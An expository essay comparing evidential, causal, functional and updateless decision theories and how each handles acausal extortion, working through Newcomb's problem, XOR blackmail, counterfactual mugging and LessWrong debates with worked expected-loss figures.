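# Why updateless and functional decision theories are exposed to acausal extortion, and why they may be able to refuse it

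## The decision theories and the shape of a threat

Acausal extortion is extortion in which the threatener and the target never communicate. An ordinary extortionist contacts its target, makes a demand and harms the target if it refuses. In the acausal case, the threatener predicts how the target would respond and acts on that prediction, and the target works out by reasoning alone that such a threatener may exist. Whether the target has a reason to give in depends on its decision theory, which is an account of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the standard account among academics, the target has no reason to give in. Under two newer accounts, updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT), it may have one, because an agent that follows either theory takes other agents' predictions of its choice into account.

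Suppose an agent lives so far away that no signal can travel between it and the target. The agent has a good model of how the target reasons, perhaps because minds like the target's are common where it lives. It wants the target to spend $1,000 on a project the agent favours, and it controls something the target values at $1,000,000, such as the welfare of people in the agent's region. If the agent predicts that the target would refuse, it destroys what it controls. The agent cannot announce any of this, but the target works out the demand on its own by thinking about what remote agents might want.

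Nothing the target does can causally affect the distant agent, so spending the $1,000 seems wasteful. Yet if the agent's model is accurate, targets who would spend the money mostly keep the $1,000,000, and targets who would refuse mostly lose it. These two arguments rest on different readings of "if I refused", and each decision theory makes one such reading precise.

### Four rules of choice

Under all four theories, an agent maximises expected utility. For each choice, it multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by the probability that outcome would have if the agent made that choice, then adds up the results. It makes the choice with the highest total. The theories disagree about how to calculate those probabilities. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) write three of the theories as variants of one formula. In the formula, P stands for the agent's probabilities,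 x for what the agent has observed, a for an available act and V for the utility of the outcome. E[V | …] is the expected value of V given whatever is to the right of the bar, and argmax picks the act that maximises this value.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) has the simplest rule:

EDT(P, x) = argmax over a of E[V | OBS = x, ACT = a]

For each possible act, an EDT agent supposes it has learnt that it will do that act and adjusts all its beliefs to fit. It then chooses the act it would be happiest to learn it will do. Every correlation between the act and the rest of the world counts, whatever produces it.

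CDT needs more than probabilities. It needs a graph G, whose arrows run from causes to effects:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E[V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x]

The do operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It sets the act to a regardless of what would normally cause it, recalculates everything causally downstream of the act, and leaves everything else as it was. A CDT agent therefore compares worlds that differ only in the act and its effects. The operator removes any correlation between the act and past events.

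FDT keeps the operator and moves the point at which it works:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

A CDT agent intervenes on a physical fact, what its body does, while an FDT agent intervenes on a mathematical fact, the output of its decision function for the inputs it has. The formula looks circular because it mentions itself. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the expression inside the brackets is only a variable in the agent's model that stands for an output the agent does not yet know. The graph must contain logical connections as well as causal ones, so that changing the function's output affects everything that depends on it.

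This wider relation is called subjunctive dependence. Two processes are subjunctively dependent when they compute the same function, so that if one's output were different, the other's would be too. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with two calculators that both work out 6288 + 1048. Both will show 7336, even if they are different makes, on different sides of the universe, with no shared history. Imagining that one shows something else while the other still shows 7336 means imagining a broken calculator or a different arithmetic. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who writes down what a calculator in Paris displays depends on that calculator both causally and subjunctively. A coincidence is not subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if someone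 had bought a green one for Paris.

A predictor with a good model of an agent is like the other calculator, because it runs, or closely approximates, the function the agent is about to run.

Nobody yet knows how an agent should find such dependences. Pearl explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for logical ones. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, and their formula takes a correct graph as given. The problem is hard because the agent has to consider what would follow if a function had an output that it mathematically cannot have.

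UDT differs from the other three in what the agent chooses. Instead of an act it picks a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every observation it might make, and it judges policies by its prior, the probabilities it held before it took account of what it has now observed. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in the reference wiki of the forum where the theory began, defines the best agent as the one with the best mapping from observations to actions by the lights of its prior beliefs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets the rule out in symbols. With π for a policy, h for a complete history of the world and U(h) for the utility of that history, it comes to this:

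EU(π) = the sum over all h of M(π, h) × U(h)

M(π, h) is the probability that h occurs if the agent's algorithm implements π. The agent finds the policy with the highest EU, then takes the action that policy assigns to its actual observation x. Because x does not appear in the sum, it does not affect which policy the agent chooses.

This is the revised form of the theory. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) proposed the original, in which the agent receives an input and looks for the best output to that input alone, tracing what follows in every world-program that contains its algorithm. A small case shows why Dai changed it. Someone copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and has each choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if their choices differ. If copy 1 assumes that copy 2 will make the same choice, A and B both look worthless. If it assumes that copy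 2 will make the opposite choice, A and B look equally good, and copy 2, reasoning in the same way, may well settle on the same letter. An agent that compares whole policies avoids this problem. It considers all four policies and finds that "A if 1, B if 2" earns the money, and both copies follow it.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case for these rules is a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take both of two boxes or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B. She has already made her prediction and left.

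A CDT agent's choice cannot change what is in box B, and the agent reasons from this. If it assigns probability p to box B being full, taking only box B is worth p × $1,000,000. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more for any p, so it takes both. The predictor can follow this reasoning, so the agent nearly always finds box B empty.

An FDT agent intervenes on the output of its decision function, and the prediction changes with that output. If the function outputs "one box", then box B is full with probability 0.99, and the expected value is $990,000. If it outputs "both", box B is full with probability 0.01, and the expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The agent therefore takes one box. Most agents who do this become rich, which Yudkowsky and Soares count as the main argument for their theory. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory*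 that in a variant with transparent boxes, taking both is still the rational choice, since it guarantees $1,000 more.

An EDT agent also takes one box, using the same numbers (the paper gives EDT's one-box figure as $999,000, an arithmetical slip), but its reasons are different, as a case without a predictor shows. Suppose a lesion in the arteries causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent refuses to smoke, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion does not model the agent or compute anything about it, so whether the agent gets cancer does not depend on the output of its decision function.

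### Two departures from causal decision theory

UDT departs from CDT in two ways that are easy to confuse. A UDT agent chooses a policy before updating on its observations, and it takes subjunctive dependence into account. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) treats these as separate insights, and an agent can do either without the other.

Choosing before updating changes the outcome in a case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and its death would be a loss to it equivalent to $1,000,000. A driver will take it to the city if it promises to withdraw $1,000 there and give her the money. She cannot enforce the promise, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, a CDT agent gains nothing by paying, so it refuses. An EDT agent also refuses. It takes correlations into account, but it has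 already updated on being safe, so paying no longer changes its estimate of the chance of rescue. Because both agents know they would refuse, they cannot promise sincerely and usually die in the desert. Before the driver assesses the promise, the policy of paying has an expected loss of $10,990, compared with $990,000 for not paying, so even a CDT agent would choose to pay if it could bind itself in advance.

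Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent that selects policies can always copy an agent that updates, since "do whatever looks best given what you see" is itself a policy. The reverse is not true. They conclude that policy selection is never worse than updating. That holds when the prior is sound and the agent correctly models what depends on its policy, but both conditions are harder to meet in cases of extortion.

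In Newcomb's problem the agent learns nothing between forming its beliefs and acting, so it has no update to forgo. If it starts thinking about policies only after the predictor has left, and counts only the causal effects of its choice, it still takes both boxes. Taking subjunctive dependence into account changes the answer. Soares and Fallenstein similarly argue that a version of CDT that selects policies would resist some blackmailers but still pay one who works from an early copy of the agent's source code, because the agent's present choice has no causal effect on that copy.

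*What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett's student thesis at Oxford, develops a theory of this mixed kind. A Barnett agent selects policies, and its graph has only causal arrows. It still takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because the thesis treats the agent's policy as a standing fact about the agent that causes both its act and the prediction. How much a theory needs subjunctive dependence therefore depends partly on where it places the policy in time. The policy may have caused the prediction if the predictor studied the agent itself, but not if the predictor reached the same answer independently, like the second calculator.

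FDT accounts for subjunctive dependence by definition, but it is less clear about whether the agent chooses acts or policies. The formula above ranges over acts, and Yudkowsky and Soares use it throughout their paper for simplicity. In two footnotes they say that they prefer a version in which the agent chooses a policy, and that as far as they can tell the difference matters only in some dilemmas with several agents. Extortion always involves at least two agents, so their preferred version is more relevant here. Even the simpler formula is partly updateless, because it lacks the condition OBS = x that appears in the CDT rule. When an FDT agent observes y instead of x, it keeps the same probabilities and intervenes on a different variable, the output of its function for input y. After receiving a blackmail letter, it can therefore still give weight to the possibility that no letter would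 have come if its function had produced a different output.

| Theory | What the agent chooses | What varies with the choice |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | An act, after updating | Everything correlated with the act |
| CDT | An act, after updating | The effects of the act |
| CDT with policy selection | A policy | The effects of the policy |
| FDT, as the 2017 formula has it | An act, without conditioning on the observation | Everything that depends on the function's output |
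| UDT, and FDT as its proponents prefer it | A policy, before updating | Everything that depends on the algorithm's policy |

Barnett accordingly describes UDT, in the graphical form that Soares and Fallenstein gave it, as the policy-based version of FDT.

### Origins

The idea of choosing policies is the older of the two. Soares and Fallenstein trace it to the philosopher David Gauthier's 1994 article *Assure and Threaten*. Dai put the pieces of UDT together in August 2009 in a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum. He wrote it partly because Eliezer Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to soon publish his "timeless decision theory", which other members of the forum were already debating. The theory in Dai's post has no explicit Bayesian updating, and the name "updateless" came later. Yudkowsky's account appeared in 2010. Soares and Fallenstein credit him and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, working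 independently, with the idea that an agent should imagine changing its algorithm's output rather than its body's motion. Their own paper and the 2017 paper in which Yudkowsky and Soares introduced FDT both came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the safety of advanced AI. Both papers contain blackmail problems in which agents that follow the new theories refuse to pay.

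### The parts of a threat

Three quantities describe any threat. The price, c, is what the target loses by giving in. The damage, D, is what it loses if the threat is carried out. The execution probability, e, is the chance that the threatener carries out the threat after a refusal. If paying guarantees that the threat won't be carried out, a target that already faces one loses c by paying and e × D on average by refusing, so it loses less by paying whenever e is greater than c/D. With a price of $1,000 and damage of $1,000,000, the two losses are equal when e is one in a thousand.

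That comparison takes the threat as given. It leaves out whether the threatener would have threatened a target with a different policy, and much of the dispute over extortion is about that omission.

A delivered threat, such as a kidnapper's note, is one that the target receives and whose damage causally depends on the target's response. All four theories take this effect into account, and a CDT agent pays whenever c is less than e × D. The target of an inferred threat never receives it and can only work it out. Whether the damage occurs depends on a prediction of the target, not on any effect of the target's act. The distant agent who wants $1,000 spent makes an inferred threat, and acausal extortion is extortion by threats of this kind.

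An inferred threat gives a CDT agent no reason to comply. Let p be the probability that the damage D occurs, which the agent's choice does not affect. The agent expects to lose p × D if it refuses and p × D + c if it complies, so it refuses for any positive c.

The result is different for an FDT agent. Suppose the distant agent predicts with 99% accuracy and destroys the $1,000,000 whenever it predicts a refusal. If the target's function outputs "pay", the target loses the $1,000 and has a 0.01 probability of also losing the $1,000,000, an expected loss of $11,000. If the function outputs "refuse", it loses the $1,000,000 with probability 0.99, an expected loss of $990,000. Subtracting $1,001,000 from each of the four payoffs in Newcomb's problem gives exactly the payoffs of this threat, with paying in place of taking one box. On these assumptions, an agent that takes one box for the reasons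 Yudkowsky and Soares give would pay the distant extortionist, and so would an EDT agent.

The figures depend on the assumption that the distant agent makes its threat and punishes predicted refusals whatever the target's policy is. In the problem that Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail, by contrast, the blackmailer threatens only those she expects to pay, so an FDT agent prevents the threat by having a policy of refusing. The figures also depend on the target knowing the threatener's aims and accuracy, and on no other distant agent wanting the opposite.

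A threat from a future agent can still be causal. Suppose a powerful agent will one day exist, read the records of what people did, and punish those who did not help bring it about. The target receives no message, but its act produces the record that leads to the punishment. The act therefore causes the damage, as it does with a kidnapper, and a CDT agent that believes the story has to weigh c against e × D like any other agent. If the later agent instead has no record of the act and punishes based on a model of the target's character, built from facts the act could not have changed, then the threat is an inferred one, and a CDT agent can ignore it.

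## How predictions of an agent's algorithm carry threats

An inferred threat reaches its target through a model of the target. Suppose the distant agent, which wants $1,000 spent and can destroy something the target values at $1,000,000, is an unconditional threatener: it punishes every refusal it predicts, whether or not it expects anyone to pay. The argument that UDT and FDT are exposed to extortion is strongest in this case, because no policy the target could adopt would have stopped the distant agent from making the threat.

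### From the model to the choice

The distant agent models how the target decides and runs the model on the target's situation, in which the target has worked out that a distant agent might exist and might want $1,000 spent. The distant agent destroys the $1,000,000 if the model outputs "refuse" and does nothing if it outputs "pay". The target knows all this, or thinks it likely enough to matter. When it imagines choosing differently, it has to decide whether the model's output would be different too.

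An FDT agent holds that if it had chosen differently, the prediction would have been different too, because an accurate model of its decision function gives the same output as the function itself. In the agent's graph of Newcomb's problem, the node for the function's output has one arrow to the agent's act, which determines whether it takes the $1,000, and another to the model's output, which determines whether the $1,000,000 is in the box. When an agent facing extortion imagines its function outputting "refuse", it changes that one node and follows both arrows in the same way. It therefore imagines a world in which the distant agent predicted the refusal and punished it for refusing.

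A CDT agent can believe the same facts about the distant agent. But it evaluates its act by intervening on it in a causal model, where the act affects only the $1,000.

For a model that is right 99% of the time, the FDT agent's expected losses of $11,000 and $990,000 break down like this:

| Output of the function | Loss if the model is right (0.99) | Loss if the model is wrong (0.01) | Expected loss |
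|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |
| Refuse | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |

More generally, if the model is right with probability q whatever the target does, paying loses c + (1 − q) × D on average and refusing loses q × D. The agent pays when

(2q − 1) × D > c

With a price of $1,000 and damage of $1,000,000, paying costs the target less on average than refusing whenever q is above 0.5005. A model barely better than a coin toss is enough because the damage is a thousand times the price. Soares and Fallenstein make a similar point about problems like Newcomb's, which people often assume need a perfect predictor. Their example is an artificial agent whose programmers know its inner workings and can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. If the distant agent were that accurate, paying would cost the target $101,000 on average and refusing would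 cost $900,000.

An FDT agent can't simply stop taking predictions of its choices into account, because it would lose what it gains from them in other cases. Yudkowsky and Soares introduce their theory partly with a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its psychological twin, who reasons the same way in a separate room. Each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector would get $1,001,000 and leave the other with nothing. CDT agents defect and get $1,000 each, while FDT agents get $1,000,000 each because they treat the twin's choice as varying with their own and so cooperate. FDT agents pay the $1,000 in the extortion case because they treat the distant agent's model of them in the same way.

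A defender of FDT also cannot easily dismiss the distant agent as unfair. Any theory does badly against someone who punishes agents for following that theory, so Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT is superior only in "fair" problems. Informally, these are problems in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. On their account, Newcomb's predictor meets this standard because she responds to predicted acts, however the agent arrives at them. The distant agent likewise responds to predicted refusals, and it punishes a CDT agent that refuses just as it punishes a person who refuses out of stubbornness and follows no decision theory.

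### What a CDT agent loses

A CDT agent refuses the distant agent's demand, and the distant agent usually punishes it. If the CDT agent understands its own reasoning, it expects this, because it knows that it will refuse and that the model has probably predicted this. It therefore puts the probability of damage at about 0.99 and calculates that paying would only raise its expected loss from $990,000 to $991,000.

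Ignoring the threat therefore saves a CDT agent $1,000 but does not protect its $1,000,000. Against this threatener, CDT agents lose $979,000 more on average than FDT agents. A causal decision theorist can answer that the agent's choice did not cause the loss, and that an agent can be blamed only for what its choice causes. This answer defends the refusal as rational, but it does not prevent the loss.

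Nobody can steer a CDT agent's choice in this way. The distant agent gets its project funded by threatening FDT agents, but gets nothing by threatening CDT agents. This difference would matter a good deal if the distant agent cared about its chances of payment, but we assume that it doesn't. If it did, it would leave alone any target it expected to refuse, whatever that target's decision theory.

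Predictors can take money from CDT agents in other ways. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a single choice in which an agent that follows CDT loses money in expectation. The paper then extends this to a diachronic Dutch book, a series of deals that the agent accepts one at a time and that together leave it worse off.

A CDT agent could also pay the distant agent if the model is a simulation so detailed that it has the target's experiences, and the target can't tell whether it is the original or the simulation. If it is the simulation, its act causes the distant agent to punish or spare the original. Suppose the target gives probability s to being the simulation, it cares what happens to the original, and simulated money is worthless. It then pays when s × D is greater than (1 − s) × c, which here means when s is above about one in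 a thousand. This reasoning is entirely causal, but it depends on a model that the target might mistake itself for, and a threatener can predict a simple choice accurately with a much cruder model.

### When an EDT agent pays

An EDT agent arrives at the same $11,000 and $990,000 by supposing that it has learnt what it will do. It pays only if several assumptions hold, one of which is that it gives some probability to each choice. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent certain it will do one thing can't work out what to expect given that it does the other, because the probabilities are undefined. It therefore does whatever it was certain it would do, including refusing if it was certain it would refuse.

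It must also not know yet whether the distant agent destroyed the $1,000,000. If it already knows, paying gives it no further evidence about that, so it keeps its $1,000.

Some defenders of EDT have amended the theory so that it agrees with CDT in more cases. In what is called the "tickle defence", Ellery Eells argued that an agent usually knows its own inclinations before it acts, so the act gives no further evidence about what produced them. Richard Jeffrey proposed a test called ratification, under which an agent should choose only acts that still look best once it supposes it has settled on them. Either proposal can yield a version of EDT that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Such a version would also refuse to pay the distant agent, because the threat has the same payoffs as Newcomb's problem minus a constant.

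### What the channel requires

The prediction's accuracy has to come from modeling the agent's reasoning. If the distant agent instead predicted from a harmless gene common among people who refuse, the gene would be like the lesion in the smoking lesion problem. An FDT agent would refuse, while an unamended EDT agent might give in.

The target must also know of the threat. A target that has never thought about distant agents won't spend the $1,000, and an agent that punishes everyone who doesn't spend it will still destroy the $1,000,000, even though the threat played no part in the target's choice. A threatener that punishes in order to get paid has no reason to punish such targets, because no policy of punishment could have changed their choice.

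Learning that acausal extortion is possible does not by itself make an agent a target, because the agent must also know of a particular threat. It has to work out what the threatener wants, since until it does, it has no way to comply. It also needs some reason to think that this threatener is more likely to exist than one with the opposite demand. If another distant agent is just as likely to exist, and would punish spending the $1,000 as severely as the first would punish keeping it, the two threats cancel in the agent's calculation and paying would only lose it $1,000.

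The hardest condition to meet may be that the threatener has a reason to carry out the threat. Once it has predicted a refusal, destroying the $1,000,000 takes effort and gains it nothing. Its punishments can't causally induce anyone far away to pay, since nobody there ever observes them. A distant agent that followed CDT would never bother. To have a reason, the distant agent must itself count what others predict: it carries out punishments because targets model agents like it, and pay only if those models show that they punish. (It might also punish out of spite, or because someone built it to, but then it needs no reason of this sort.)

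The target therefore also needs a good model of the threatener. If the target can't distinguish a distant agent that really punishes from one that only wants to seem as if it does, its decision whether to comply will be the same in either case, and the distant agent can skip the punishment without affecting that decision. A target that realises this has grounds for setting the execution probability, e, close to zero. When the target has only a vague picture of the distant agent, as a person imagining aliens would, this is a strong reason to doubt that the threat is real.

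These doubts can all go into the formula. Let r be the probability that a threatener exists with this demand and with a model that really does track the target's function. Leaving rival threateners aside, an FDT agent pays when

r × e × (2q − 1) × D > c

With the figures above, r × e must exceed about one in 980. If the damage were $1,000,000,000, the threshold would fall to about one in 980,000. A target therefore can't justify refusing just by showing that the threat is improbable, because the damage may be large enough to offset the low probability.

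### XOR blackmail

Not every correlation between a target's choice and a misfortune gives an FDT agent a reason to pay. Soares and Fallenstein constructed a case that shows this, under the name of evidential blackmail. An artificial agent trades on the stock market and has grown rich. There are rumours about the head of a company it has invested in, and it puts the chance of a scandal at 0.4%. A scandal would cost it $150 million. A researcher known for her honesty has the agent's source code and can predict it perfectly. She finds out whether there will be a scandal, predicts whether the agent would pay her $100 million on receiving a certain message, and sends the message in just two cases:

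- there is no scandal, and the agent will pay
- there is a scandal, and the agent will not pay

The message explains this procedure and asks for the $100 million. Yudkowsky and Soares retell the story with a rumour of termites, $1,000,000 in damage and a demand for $1,000. They call it XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

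An EDT agent pays. Given that it has the message, paying would mean that there is no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing would mean that there is one and a loss of $150 million. Yet the researcher has no hand in the scandal. What an agent's policy does change is when the message arrives:

| Policy on receiving the message | If there is a scandal (0.4%) | If there is no scandal (99.6%) | Expected loss |
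|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | No message; loses $150 million | Message; pays $100 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuse | Message; loses $150 million | No message; loses nothing | $0.6 million |

The agent that pays nearly always hears from the researcher, and nearly always gives her $100 million for the news that nothing is wrong. The philosopher David Lewis called this sort of conduct "an irrational policy of managing the news". The tickle defence doesn't help, as Yudkowsky and Soares note, because an EDT agent pays even if it knows its own inclinations perfectly. The message logically links its choice to whether there is a scandal, and self-knowledge doesn't remove that link. Ratification fails too, since the agent pays even when it already knows that it will.

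The example depends on the researcher predicting perfectly. If she were right only 99% of the time, some messages would reach agents who refuse and face no scandal. Conditional on refusing, an EDT agent would then put the chance of a scandal at about 28%, for an expected loss of roughly $43 million, so it would keep its $100 million. With these stakes, the agent pays only if she is right at least about 99.8% of the time. The termite version tolerates more prediction error because the damage is a thousand times the amount demanded.

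CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, but for different reasons. A CDT agent refuses because paying cannot cause or prevent a scandal. An FDT agent refuses because the output of its function affects whether the message arrives, but not whether there is a scandal. Yudkowsky and Soares ask each agent, after it has received the letter and refused, what would have happened if it had paid. The CDT agent replies that it would still have had the letter and the termites, and would have lost another $1,000, which implies that a perfect predictor would have made a mistake. The FDT agent replies that the predictor would have foreseen the payment and never sent the letter.

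A small change to the story turns it into a threat. In the new version, the researcher can start a scandal herself, and she does so whenever she predicts that the agent won't pay, regardless of her chances of being paid. Paying now costs about $100 million and refusing about $150 million. An FDT agent pays, because whether the scandal happens now depends on the researcher's model of the agent. In the original story, the scandal doesn't depend on that model, however well the researcher predicts.

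### The exposure claim on LessWrong

Much of the early argument about exposure took place in forum comments. *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* (Soares, 2014), a LessWrong post by a later co-author of the FDT paper, used a version of the twin prisoner's dilemma to argue against CDT. In the comments, Soares added that a CDT agent able to rewrite its own code would still be vulnerable to anyone with a copy of its original code, who could give it a problem on which it would do badly and, in some unusual cases, could blackmail it.

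One commenter thought that UDT had a bigger problem than CDT. The commenter argued that someone with the original code of a self-modifying CDT agent could punish the agent but not manipulate it. A UDT agent, on this view, could be manipulated by telling it that it is about to be simulated and that the real agent will be punished if the simulation misbehaves. The UDT agent would change its behaviour in response to this threat, while the CDT agent would not.

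A defender of UDT replied that the CDT agent ignores the warning and suffers the punishment, while the UDT agent changes its behaviour only if the punishment is harsh enough to make changing the better option. Another reply was that the warning changes a UDT agent's behaviour only when the adversary decides to extort regardless of how likely the extortion is to succeed.

The critic and the defender are both right about the case as they describe it, because the critic is asking which agents can be influenced and the defender which agents lose more. The case combines ordinary and acausal extortion. The agent receives a message, as it would from a kidnapper, but the punishment depends on the simulation and not on what the real agent does afterward. For that reason a CDT agent ignores the threat, and it would do the same if it had inferred the threat instead of being told. But the critic goes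 too far in saying that the old code gives no leverage over a CDT agent. An extortionist who uses the code to predict that the agent will pay, and then makes an ordinary threat with a deadline, can collect.

The critic was asked for a case in which a well-informed CDT agent does better than a UDT agent, and offered one without any threats. In a large population, 99% of agents follow UDT and 1% follow CDT. They meet in pairs, without knowing who is who, and play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The UDT agents reason that their opponent will almost certainly do what they do, so they cooperate and average 1.98. The CDT agents defect and average 2.98. The defender was unimpressed, since the UDT agents would get only 1 each if they all defected, and they have no reason to mind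 that a few others do well at their expense. But the defender also accepted that the UDT agents would have a reason to defect if someone had put the defectors there because UDT agents could be counted on to cooperate. That person would be exploiting how UDT agents respond to predictions, much as an extortionist does.

Soares's post had claimed that problems like Newcomb's are the norm in real life, because people constantly judge how others think. Another commenter objected that real life, on that description, also contains blackmail, which UDT does not handle. In the comments on *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, Soares agreed that UDT performs poorly on some problems like Newcomb's, and he denied that UDT is the final answer.

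The critic compared UDT with a CDT agent that rewrites itself, but such an agent may not end up with all of UDT's exposure to threats. Anthony DiGiovanni, commenting under *responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game*, argues that a CDT agent would commit to behaving like a UDT or FDT agent only in cases where the commitment causally influences other people's predictions. That includes a threatener that studies the agent after the rewrite, but not the distant agent, which modeled its target without any contact. A CDT agent that rewrote itself for causal reasons would therefore keep refusing the distant agent's threats.

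## How judging policies from a prior keeps ruled-out threats in play

In the cases so far, the target had some reason to think the threatener was real. An updateless agent can also give in to a threatener that its evidence has almost ruled out, because it chooses its policy using its prior, which later evidence doesn't change.

An updateless agent still responds to what it sees, because its policy can be conditional, such as "take an umbrella if the sky is dark." What happens on clear days doesn't depend on what the agent does on dark ones, so it can choose the best action for each kind of day separately, just as it would if it had updated. It behaves differently only when events in one possible world depend on what it would do in another. A predictor can create such a dependence by rewarding or punishing the agent in one world for what it would have done in another.

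### A threatener that probably does not exist

Suppose an agent's prior gives a 1% chance that a certain unconditional threatener exists. The threatener would demand $1,000 and threaten $1,000,000 in damage, and it predicts perfectly and carries out every threat. The agent then surveys the region where the threatener would have to live and finds it empty, which cuts the probability to one in a million. If the threatener exists, it punishes any agent that would refuse to pay after an empty survey.

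An agent that takes predictions into account but updates on the survey uses the new probability of one in a million. Refusing costs it $1 on average (one in a million times $1,000,000) and paying costs $1,000, so it refuses. An updateless agent still uses the original 1%, so refusing costs it $10,000 on average, and it pays the $1,000 instead. It would still pay if the survey had lowered the probability to one in a trillion.

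The threat depends on the condition about the empty survey. To lower the threatener's probability from 1% to one in a million, an empty survey must be about ten thousand times likelier without the threatener than with it, so in a world where the threatener exists, the survey almost always finds it. If the threatener cared only about what the agent does in the threatener's own world, the agent could adopt the policy "pay unless the survey finds nothing". Judged from the prior, refusing after an empty survey would cost about $1, while paying would cost about $990, because the survey comes back empty about 99% of the time. The updateless agent would therefore refuse, as the updating agent does.

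The ruled-out threateners that can still get what they demand are therefore those that punish an agent for what it would do in worlds where they do not exist. A threatener might do this because it wants its project funded in every possible world, including those where the threatener does not exist, or because somebody built it to.

FDT agents face the same problem. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), which compares the theories using causal diagrams, describes FDT's original definition as a combination of updatelessness and a different notion of causality. The paper uses the word "updatelessness" rather than "policy selection" because an agent that selects a policy after conditioning on its observations does not get the intended effect. Such an agent would choose the best policy given the empty survey, which is to refuse.

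### The coin case

A coin toss makes the dependence between worlds explicit. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, she asks the target for $1,000. On heads, she asks for nothing, but she inflicts $1,000,000 of damage if she predicts that the target would have refused to pay on tails. The target knows all this and sees the coin land tails.

| Policy on tails | Loss if heads | Loss if tails | Expected loss by the prior |
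|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $1,000 | $500 |
| Refuse | $1,000,000 | $0 | $500,000 |

An updating agent refuses because it considers only the tails column. An updateless agent decides by the last column, so it pays even though it knows that the coin landed tails and that the predictor will never harm it.

With a perfect predictor, an updateless agent pays even if the coin is biased, as long as its prior probability of heads was more than about one in a thousand. It can also pay when the predictor is imperfect. If she is right 99% of the time and the coin is fair, paying costs $5,500 on average and refusing costs $495,000.

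This case is a hostile version of counterfactual mugging. In the usual version, the predictor asks for $100 on tails, and on heads she gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid. Judged from the prior, a policy of paying is worth $4,950. Lowering both heads payoffs by the same amount can turn the reward for payers into a punishment for refusers, but it doesn't change the difference between the two payoffs. An agent that compares policies by expected utility therefore can't accept the offer and reject the threat merely because one is friendly and the other is hostile. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Updateless decision theories* lists resisting simple forms of blackmail and paying in counterfactual mugging as traits of agents that follow these theories.

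The result changes if the predictor forecast the target's policy before tossing the coin and set up the scheme only because she expected payment. An updateless agent then refuses, because a policy of paying loses $500 on average, whereas under a policy of refusing there is no scheme and it loses nothing.

*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, an essay on why debates about FDT go in circles, makes the same assumption in an ordinary blackmail case. A near-perfect predictor demands $100 to keep an embarrassing fact quiet. He loses a little by making the threat, and would not have made it if he had not predicted payment. In a similar problem that Soares and Fallenstein call counterfactual blackmail, the best policy is to refuse even after seeing that the blackmailer has released a damaging computer virus. Setting aside its evidence leads an updateless agent to refuse a threat it can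 see, but also to pay because of one it knows will never be carried out.

The reversal has little margin for error. A target with a policy of refusing still suffers if the predictor wrongly expected it to pay and discovers her mistake after the coin lands heads, or if she was an unconditional threatener. In either case, refusing loses $500,000 on average, while paying loses $500. If the combined chance of these two cases is above about one in a thousand, paying is again the better policy by the prior, at least for a single scheme considered alone. The target can't tell from seeing tails which kind of predictor it faces.

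### What the agent gains by setting evidence aside

The main defence of this behaviour is that the same disregard of evidence earns updateless agents more money in other problems. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if she predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, would leave the other $1,000 behind. CDT and EDT agents that see the million take both boxes, because they see a choice between a sure $1,000,000 and a sure $1,001,000. But the predictor is right 99% of the time, so these agents almost always face a choice between nothing and $1,000 instead, as *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* points out. Judged only by what the agent can see, leaving the $1,000 is as wasteful as paying on tails, but an updateless agent would leave it, and so it nearly always finds the million.

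The two cases differ, though, in what the agent has gained from its policy. The agent looking at a full box has the million in front of it because of its policy, just as Parfit's hitchhiker is alive because of a policy of paying in the city. The agent that sees tails has gained nothing, because its policy would have benefited it only if the coin had landed heads. One could accept the first kind of sacrifice and reject the second.

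Defenders of updateless theories reply that this distinction appears only after the toss. Before the toss, under every theory discussed here, including CDT, the agent should bind itself to pay on tails, provided the predictor would take this into account. An agent that will refuse on tails therefore has a reason to change itself in advance, and defenders count this against updating. Whether an updateless agent would keep its own theory is a separate question. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some basic results on when agents keep their properties over time, and covers several versions of UDT.

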